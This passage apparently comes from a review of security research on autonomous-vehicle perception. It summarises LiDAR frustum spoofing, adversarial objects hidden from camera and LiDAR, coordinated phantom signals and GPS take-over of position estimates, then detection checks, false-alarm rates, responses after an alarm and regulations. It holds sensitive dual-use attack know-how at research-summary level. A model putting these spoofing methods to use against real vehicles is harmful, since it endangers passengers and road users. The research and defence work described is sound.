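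### False points that agree with the image

False LiDAR points do not contradict the camera if they lie in the same direction as a real object. A single camera measures direction but not distance. It records a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead in this pixel column, counted from the centre of the image:

u = f·X/Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. A point twice as far ahead and twice as far to the side has the same ratio X/Z, so it falls in the same image column, and height determines the row in the same way. The box around a car in an image therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Any LiDAR point inside the frustum matches the car's box.

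Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 25 metres ahead. Its frustum is about 4 degrees wide, or 2.3 metres across at a distance of 32 metres. If an attacker places false points there, the camera image appears to confirm them because it shows a car in that direction.

In a simulated attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, 20 randomly scattered false lidar points made the detector Frustum PointNet miss a real car. The car was 25 metres away and returned 238 points of its own, and the false points lay 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet outputs only one three-dimensional box for each box in the image. It placed that box around the false points, so it detected nothing at the car's true position.

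The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which use sensor fusion. For each real car in the KITTI validation data, they tried adding between 2 and 200 false points at distances from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. They called a car "attackable" if at least one combination of point count and distance created a false object. Nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 metres away were attackable, but an attacker who picks a single combination will often fail, so the attack success rate would be lower. At 35 metres, at least one combination could hide about half of the cars from every detector except EPNet.

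A tracker would reject a car that suddenly jumped 20 metres, so the attack has to move the false points gradually. At a simulated junction, the researchers injected points ten times over two seconds, bringing them closer each time. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision about one second later. In a motorway example, five injections in one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it.

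The attack also made Baidu's Apollo brake to a stop for a false object in a simulator, but the team altered recorded data and replayed Apollo's commands instead of attacking it live. In the physical demonstration, a laser aimed over the top of a car placed points at chosen distances in the car's frustum. The LiDAR and the laser were stationary, but the car between them moved in some runs.

The demonstration used a VLP-16, an old LiDAR with predictable timing that researchers have found unusually easy to spoof. On a LiDAR with random timing, the false points would scatter along the beam, staying inside the frustum but no longer forming a compact cluster. The study did not test whether the attack would still work with scattered points.

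Natural disturbances could also mislead a detector through the same ambiguity. Spray behind a lorry can produce LiDAR points within the lorry's frustum, so a detector might place the lorry too close. Radar could expose the error by measuring the distance independently, but the detectors in the 75 million simulations used only cameras and LiDAR.

### One object that deceives several sensors

An object's shape affects both the pixels it fills and the LiDAR points it returns, so one object can mislead both sensors without any electronics. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed traffic cones, benches and toy cars that neither sensor's network would detect. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object and moved points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. After each change, they simulated the image and the LiDAR points, then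 used the networks' gradients to choose the next change.

Apollo's LiDAR processing made it difficult to optimize the object's shape using gradients, because it counts the points in each cell of a grid. A small change in shape usually moves no point into another cell, so the count stays the same and provides no gradient. The researchers replaced the count with a smooth approximation in which a point near a boundary belongs partly to both cells.

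An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, so a successful attack would defeat even a rule that accepts any object either sensor reports. The researchers placed each type of object 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 KITTI scenes. Attacks with cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and those with toy cars succeeded in 91% to 97%, depending on the pair of networks. Random dents of about the same size hid a cone in only 8% of scenes. Toy cars designed for one pair of networks also worked against other pairs about 75% of the time, but all the networks came from Apollo or Autoware.

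Cao and colleagues inserted these objects digitally, and their physical evidence comes from two smaller experiments. In one, they drove a LiDAR-equipped car around a 75-centimetre cube on a quiet road. An older Apollo network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the specially shaped one in 1 of 108. The team lost access to the car before they could test the camera.

The other experiment used a phone camera and a LiDAR to view a printed cone about 15 centimetres tall on a miniature road. Both networks missed the cone in 18 of 20 positions, while an ordinary cone went undetected in one. Scaled up to a real road, the cone was only 3 to 3.5 metres away. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit a full-sized version of the printed cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary cone.

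Adding radar might not help much in detecting a plastic cone, which reflects radar weakly and doesn't move, so the software may discard its echo. A large metal object is harder to hide from radar, but Zhu, Miao and colleagues have hidden cars from it with metal tiles. Their later paper, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), presents objects designed to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Khan and colleagues describe the attack as combining reflective objects with adversarial patches, and classify it as white-box.

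An object that gives all three sensors misleading data at the same time removes the main benefit of having a third sensor. The effect resembles a common-cause failure, such as one caused by fog, except that the attacker chooses the cause to exploit the vehicle's neural networks.

### Coordinated false signals

An attacker could instead send each sensor a separate false signal and make the signals agree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes an attack in which an infrared projector would create the image of a pedestrian or car for the camera while a second device injected matching points into the LiDAR. An early-fusion system would look up the image features at each false point and find those of a pedestrian or car.

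The fake image and the fake lidar points would have to line up closely. A pedestrian half a metre wide fills about one degree at 30 metres, so a one-degree error would move the image completely off the points. They would also have to be closely timed, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. Many car cameras also have filters that block infrared light, and strong sunlight can wash out a projection.

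Khan and Hasan avoided these difficulties by editing KITTI scenes instead of building a projector or LiDAR spoofer. They pasted pictures of real cars and pedestrians into 400 scenes and added matching clusters of LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the right class with a score above 0.5 and a box that overlapped the intended position. This happened in 342 scenes (85.5%), for 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians. The average score was 0.75 for the accepted cars and 0.56 for the accepted pedestrians, just above the threshold.

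It is unclear whether the false images contributed to this result. The detector, PointPillars, was designed to use only LiDAR. Vora and colleagues had shown that a modified version can also process image scores attached to each LiDAR point. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline of this type, but they do not report how the detector performed without the false images. They attribute the phantom in one of their illustrations to the injected LiDAR points.

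The experiment lacks a comparison that inserts the same LiDAR points into the same scenes without changing the images. If the detector still reported about 85% of the phantoms, coordinating the two signals would have added nothing, and the experiment would be another example of LiDAR spoofing. If the rate fell to 20%, that would mean fusion normally rejects the false points and the matching image defeated it. A further test with the image offset from the points by a few degrees would show how precisely the signals must agree.

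Even a large difference would not necessarily mean that the fusion network is flawed, because the false data imitated real pedestrians and cars in both sensors, and a detector that rejected such data might also miss real people. Whether an attacker could produce such convincing signals on a road is more important, and this experiment assumes that they could.

### Taking over a position estimate

Fusion also helps a car determine its own position. Apollo combines GPS, motion sensors and a LiDAR system that matches scans to a detailed map. An attacker can spoof GPS by sending imitation satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones, which makes the receiver calculate a false position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) examined whether the other sensors would correct the error.

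Apollo uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new reading. In one dimension, the update is:

new estimate = x + K·(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

Here x is the predicted position, z is the reading, and P and R are the variances of the prediction and the reading, which measure their uncertainty. The larger P is, the more weight the filter gives the reading. An outlier test rejects a reading if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds about 3.84.

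Suppose GPS readings have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the prediction has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. K is then 0.2, and the largest false offset that passes the test is 22 centimetres, so one false reading can move the estimate by about 4 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation grows to 20 centimetres, K rises to 0.8 and the largest offset that passes rises to 44 centimetres. One false reading can then move the estimate by 35 centimetres, eight times as far.

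Apollo receives five LiDAR positions for every GPS reading, and these normally correct the error that a false GPS reading causes in its position estimate. But if the LiDAR is also uncertain, its corrections are weak and the error grows with each false reading. Eventually, the correct LiDAR positions are so far from the estimate that the filter rejects them as outliers. Shen's team calls this the take-over effect.

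The researchers searched for the most damaging false positions in ten-second windows of a four-minute drive in California. In 76% of the windows, even the worst attack could not produce the 0.9-metre error needed to push a car off a local road. In 14%, the error could exceed 2 metres. In a simulated drive with no sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres. Fusion therefore protected the car well when its sensors were accurate, but ordinary noise and inaccuracy made it vulnerable to attack.

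An attacker can wait for a vulnerable period. If 14% of ten-second periods were vulnerable, independently of one another, at least one would occur within two minutes about 84% of the time. Shen and colleagues designed an attack that watches for signs of a vulnerable period and then rapidly increases the false offset. They tested it on six recordings of real drives and allowed two minutes per attempt.

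| Attack settings | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording | At least 97% | At least 91.3% |
| Settings chosen in advance | 84.2% | 80.7% |

The second row is closer to what a real attacker could achieve. Finding those settings took up to half a day of trial attacks, which were kept small enough to avoid obvious danger. The study also assumes that the attacker follows the car and tracks its position precisely.

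The researchers tested the attack on recorded drives, in which the cars could not respond, but modelling the effect of steering changed success rates by less than 4%. If the position estimate shifts to the right, the car steers left to return to the calculated lane centre. Detecting other vehicles correctly does not prevent this, because the design they studied relies only on the position estimate to keep the car on the road. A system that also compared its position with visible lane lines might detect the error.

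### What fusion costs an attacker

Attacks on fused systems make up a small part of the research. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attacked a system with several types of sensor, including those by Cheng, Hallyburton, Cao, Zhu and Shen. They count 41 studies that interfere with sensor input, 7 that target the processing of sensor data and 6 that act at the fusion stage, with some studies in more than one category. The first group is probably the largest because an outside attacker normally has to work through the sensors.

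Only 15 of the 48 studies in the review, which covers work published from 2019 to 2025, include real-world tests. According to the review, researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it stops their own attack. Publication bias could also make fusion look less secure than it is, because attacks that fusion defeats are less likely to be published. The small number of successful attacks on fusion is therefore weak evidence about how secure it is.

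Fusion makes most of these attacks harder. An attacker can place a phantom on an empty stretch of road to fool a LiDAR-only car, while the frustum attack requires a real object in the right direction. The camera patches and shaped objects were designed with full knowledge of the target networks, which a manufacturer can keep secret. An attacker who sends separate false signals to two sensors must also aim accurately at both.

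| Study | What the attacker needs | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Full knowledge of the network | Photographs from a tripod, combined with recorded LiDAR data |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | A real object in line with the false points | Real laser and LiDAR, both stationary |
| Cao and colleagues | Full knowledge of both networks | Driven car for LiDAR alone; miniature road for both sensors |
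| Khan and Hasan | Two false signals that match in place and time | Data inserted into recordings |
| Shen and colleagues | A vehicle that follows and tracks the target | Data inserted into recordings of real drives |

Of these five studies, only Cao's physically tested an attack on a moving vehicle, and that test used only the LiDAR. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also used a LiDAR detector alone to measure their removal attack at 60 kilometres per hour. These results support the claim that an attacker can deceive one sensor of a moving car, but they do not show whether the camera or radar would have prevented a crash. Researchers could test this on a track by attacking a moving car while its complete fusion system is running and recording whether it brakes in time.

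## Detecting untrustworthy sensor data and responding safely

A car cannot stop someone from shining a laser at it, but its software can check whether the resulting data make sense. A useful check flags a large share of attacks (a high detection rate) and a small share of normal data (a low false-alarm rate). It should also withstand an adaptive attacker, who knows how the check works and designs the attack to pass it.

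### Objects that do not block the laser

A real car blocks the laser beams that hit it, which leaves a gap, or shadow, in the points behind it. In a phantom car made of 60 or 200 false points, those points replace the returns from only some of the beams. The other beams pass through the place where the car appears to be and return points from the road beyond.

CARLO, a check from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tests whether a detected car is a phantom in two ways. A quick test calculates what share of the lidar points in the car's direction lie behind its bounding box. A slower test divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that laser beams passed through. In both tests, a high share suggests a phantom. The slower test separated real cars from fake ones completely but took about 100 milliseconds per car, as long as a whole scan.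 CARLO uses it only when the quick test is inconclusive, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

On KITTI recordings, CARLO cut the average success rate of creation attacks to about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it flagged were fake, and the few real ones were all at least 40 metres away. The 99.5% figure depends on how many fakes the test contains, so it does not give the false-alarm rate. On a road without attackers, every car that CARLO flagged would be real. The team also tried an adaptive attack that shrank the detected box to leave less empty space inside it. This attack failed, but it could only move or rotate the false points as a group.

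*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) examines the shadow behind each object, searching the first 20 centimetres above the ground and giving more weight to points near the object or the shadow's centre line. In 600 KITTI scenes with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists, it detected 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects, often because a taller object stood behind them.

An attacker who knows about this check could put false points in a real car's shadow to make the car look fake. Shadow-Catcher has a second stage to recognise this trick, and by calculation, an attacker with full knowledge of that stage would need at least 200 points to fool it. The best spoofing equipment of the time could place 200 points, but researchers later placed more than 6,000 on the VLP-16. A phantom that dense could also pass the original check, because each false point replaces the real point behind it, so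 the phantom would cast a realistic shadow.

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both did worse when other researchers tested them. Hallyburton and colleagues found that CARLO protected LiDAR-only detectors only against phantoms close in front of the car, and that noisy shadow estimates limited Shadow-Catcher. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues observed that CARLO can also assist a removal attack. If a few points of a real obstacle survive the attack and the detector still finds it, CARLO may discard the sparse detection as a phantom.

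Shadows, which appear as gaps in the scan, can also reveal hidden objects. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searches for these gaps and traces each one to its cause. However, a wet patch or a mirror on the road can leave a gap even when there is no obstacle.

### Objects with no history

Real cars do not suddenly appear 6 metres ahead. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a check based on this fact. A network uses earlier scans to predict what should occupy each cell of an overhead map. If the detector reports a car where most of the cells should be empty background, 3D-TC2 flags the car as suspect. The check detected more than 98% of fake cars.

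*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tracks points instead of boxes. It estimates how each point is moving, shifts the points from the previous ten scans to where they should be now, and overlays the new scan. A cluster that contains only new points is suspicious. The table gives the paper's results on nuScenes for phantoms of up to 200 points. False alarms are the share of normal scans that each check flagged.

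| Check | Fake cars detected | Fake cyclists detected | Fake pedestrians detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 47.2% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| ADoPT | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 4.5% |

CARLO did no better than chance here. This may be partly because the table gives results per scan, not per object. If the check wrongly flags 6% of objects, it will flag about 46% of scans that contain ten objects. CARLO also relies on the detector's bounding boxes, which fitted poorly on this dataset.

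ADoPT's reported results somewhat overstate how well it would work in a car. For phantoms of up to 64 points, it detected 85.4% with 9.3% false alarms, but only after Cho and colleagues changed its settings to suit that attack. On the road, the type of attack would not be known in advance. The check also took 2.1 seconds per scan on their computer, in which time a car at 60 kilometres per hour covers 35 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds but was less accurate.

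Both teams tested only phantoms that appeared in a single scan, with no trace in earlier ones. An attacker who introduces a phantom at a distance and gradually brings it closer, as in the frustum attack, gives it a plausible history. The checks could also mistake a child who runs out from behind a van for a phantom, because the child is missing from earlier scans too.

Evidence from camera systems suggests that adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade a particular defense, can greatly reduce detection. PercepGuard (2023) checks whether an object's last ten bounding boxes move as expected for its class. It originally detected 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow a person, an attack designed to keep the boxes consistent reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%. This is below its false-alarm rate, so an alarm would carry no useful information.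 On driving data, PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), where the attack slightly shifts the boxes around real cars instead of adding or removing objects.

### Traces in the raw signal

Some attacks are easier to recognise before the sensor has turned its signal into points. Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once in different directions, and the real echoes differ because each beam hits something different. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it reaches all the receivers with the same pattern of pulses, which can reveal the attack.

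Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, trained a network to find and remove that shared pattern and recover the weaker echoes underneath. They trained it only on simulated attacks, whose pulses had random timing errors of up to 20 nanoseconds, then tested it on a near-production LiDAR. The network recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by jamming when the LiDAR was stationary, but only 73% in the driving test. Even this partial recovery is more useful than an alarm.

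In *From Lab to Road* (2025), Suzuki, Sato and colleagues also worked on detecting attacks against fast-moving cars. Nagata and colleagues describe their method as using raw waveforms, which commercial LiDARs rarely make available, so a carmaker would need the LiDAR supplier's cooperation. Suppliers can also build protection into the sensor. A 2026 prototype chip with pulse fingerprinting preserved 73% of points under attack. Fingerprinting cannot detect mirrors, but *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses software to remove the false points they create.

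In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied lasers that add bright streaks or green circles to camera images. Their detector combines simple colour and image filters, which catch the obvious patterns, with geometric features that help with subtler ones. It was over 90% accurate on a compact computer. Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so a detector with this score could still wrongly flag nearly a tenth of normal images, or more if the test contained few normal images. The attacks also used fixed patterns, whereas an attacker who knew the filters could choose other colours or shapes.

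### Sensors that disagree

The most obvious check for a car with several sensors is to compare their readings. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) compares depth estimates from cameras and LiDAR to detect an attack and identify which sensor was attacked. Identifying the sensor generally takes a third measurement, because two conflicting readings do not show which is wrong.

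Sensors often disagree even when they are not under attack. If a camera misses 4% of objects and a LiDAR independently misses 3%, as in the earlier fusion example, they disagree on about 6.8% of objects. In dense fog, with miss rates of 60% and 50%, they disagree on half of all objects. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) attributes the high false-alarm rate of one camera-LiDAR check to such disagreements, which are worst for distant objects.

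Several sensors of the same type are easier to compare and can fill in one another's gaps. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) simulated removal attacks on one of a car's overlapping LiDARs. The software simply merged the points from all of them. With the strongest attacks, success rates for hiding vehicles fell by about 65% to 75% with two LiDARs and by 83% with three, compared with one. For pedestrians, one of the two attacks still worked a quarter as often against three LiDARs as against one, and the detector was poor at finding simulated pedestrians even without an attack.

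The benefit depends on the overlap. Lee and colleagues write that most autonomous vehicles have overlap, whereas the researchers who spoofed LiDARs at 60 kilometres per hour expect little overlap.

Comparing sensors cannot reveal false signals that agree. The coordinated attack that Khan and Hasan simulated and the frustum attack are both designed to produce such signals.

### Certified defences against patches

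Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that worked only against the attacks used to test them. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular result, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first such proof against patches that hide objects from a detector.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides and repeats. As long as some line misses the patch hiding a pedestrian, at least one of these partial images contains none of the patch, and the detector may find the pedestrian there. The software then adds any objects found only in partial images to the list from the full image.

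To certify a pedestrian, a separate procedure checks every allowed position of the patch. At each position, at least one half-image must exclude the patch and still produce a box with the right class that covers part of the pedestrian. The share of objects that pass is the certified recall. DetectorGuard certified only about 30% of objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard and lost about 1% of normal performance.

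The proof covers one patch of limited size that hides an object, but not a patch that creates a false object or sound that blurs the whole image. The size limit is a share of the image, so a patch can exceed it as the car approaches. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a limit of 1% allows a square patch 144 pixels wide. If a 1.7-metre pedestrian 40 metres away appears 100 pixels tall, a square patch 1 metre wide exceeds this limit once the car is within about 16 metres. Computing time is another obstacle, because ten vertical and ten horizontal lines require 40 extra runs of the detector for every image.

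Road signs are harder to protect because their meaning depends on a small symbol. A mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained classifiers on signs partly hidden by the defence's own masks, which raised certified accuracy from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%. Accuracy against actual patches was higher, at 80.9–85.7%, because a sign without a certified guarantee may still be classified correctly under the attacks tested.

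These guarantees require the defender to assume a maximum patch size. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed to provide them for image classifiers, but leaves patches of unknown size and video to future work.

### How false alarms add up

A car that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 36 false alarms an hour, and ADoPT's 4.5% rate would produce 1,620. Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% rate applies to each object, so in a scene with ten objects it would falsely flag at least one about half the time.

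Attacks are also rare. Suppose one frame in ten million is under attack, and a check detects 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Over ten million frames, or about 280 hours of driving, the check would raise roughly one true alarm and 10,000 false ones. If the car stopped for every alarm, nearly all of those stops would be unnecessary. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.000003%, and published rates are all far higher.

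Requiring five alarms in a row helps if errors in successive frames are independent. ADoPT's 4.5% error rate would then produce a false alarm about once in 160 hours. But a hedge behind a parked car can cause errors in many successive frames. If the 36 hourly errors of the check with a 0.1% error rate came in bursts of ten frames, every burst would pass the five-frame test, and the car would still have three or four false alarms an hour.

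Waiting for five frames also takes half a second, during which a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 8 metres, a large part of the 28 metres it needs to stop. The rule also lets some attacks through, because a check that independently catches 95% of attacked frames catches five particular frames in a row only 77% of the time.

### What the car can do after an alarm

Slowing down is a sensible first response to a doubtful alarm because it does little harm if the alarm is false. Slowing gently from 60 to 30 kilometres per hour takes about 4 seconds and 50 metres, and reduces the stopping distance from 28 metres to 9. The car then needs to detect obstacles only at short range, where its sensors work better. Slowing gently helps little if the obstacle is already close.

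The car can also rely more on its other sensors if it can identify the unreliable one. If someone jams the LiDAR in one direction, the camera and radar may still cover that area, but usually less well, as the K-Radar tests with damaged LiDAR showed. Switching to other sensors therefore makes more sense if the car also slows down.

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready to drive. At Level 2, high-speed attacks or sudden glare may leave little time for a warning like Tesla's to help. At Level 3, the driver may have been looking elsewhere. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds for an unresponsive driver before it begins to stop by itself. At 60 kilometres per hour, it travels 167 metres in that time while relying on sensors already flagged as unreliable.

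A driverless taxi must reach a minimal risk condition without help. Stopping in its lane requires the least perception but may leave it in fast traffic. Pulling over is usually safer for the passengers, but the car must first find a clear space beside the road, possibly using the sensor that failed. Pulling over can also injure someone if the car has misinterpreted its surroundings, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

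### Stopping as the attacker's goal

A stopped car is not necessarily safe, as the Philadelphia crash showed. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022), a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles, warns that braking hard for a phantom obstacle can injure passengers. A phantom can also keep a car waiting at a green light and block traffic.

A safety check can make it easier for an attacker to stop a vehicle. If the vehicle stops whenever its sensor data look suspicious, the attacker only has to make the data look suspicious, rather than create a phantom that the detector accepts as a car. In Shadow-Catcher, a single false point at the most heavily weighted place in a shadow can trigger the first alarm. Combining a highly sensitive check with an automatic stop would let anyone with a suitable laser halt traffic.

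The response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. A single alarm might justify easing off the accelerator, while hard braking might require an obstacle that persists or that a second sensor confirms. But waiting for a second sensor can be fatal when the obstacle is real, as with the Tesla's emergency braking rule in Williston. A car could also continue at walking pace where its other sensors show a clear path, since a roadside laser affects only a limited area. That would make it harder for an attacker to keep the car stopped, although someone following it could attack again. No published experiment has compared these strategies on a complete vehicle under attack.

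### What standards and rules require

Three international documents cover different parts of the problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera cannot detect a pedestrian in low sun. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test their system under those conditions, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no maximum miss rate for a detector, and it excludes cybersecurity threats.

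ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks. Under this standard, a manufacturer identifies what an attacker could damage and how, and rates the harm and feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment required. The manufacturer then decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it. A company could follow the standard and still conclude that spoofing the LiDAR of a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour is too difficult to justify a new defence.

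UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling cars in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors and false satellite-navigation messages, and manufacturers must test whether their protections work. It does not specify which attacks they must test against, such as a particular laser, adversarial patch or radar signal, or what success rate the car must achieve.

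Rules specific to automated driving take a similar approach. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a global regulation based on audits of the manufacturer, a documented safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in use. In the United States, NHTSA's crash-reporting order, revised in June 2025, applies only after a crash.

The ISO standards, Regulation 155 and the US order do not prescribe a sensor-spoofing test, so whether a car undergoes one depends largely on its manufacturer's risk assessment. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA is more explicit about the attacks and advises manufacturers to consider LiDAR and radar spoofing, camera blinding and altered road signs.
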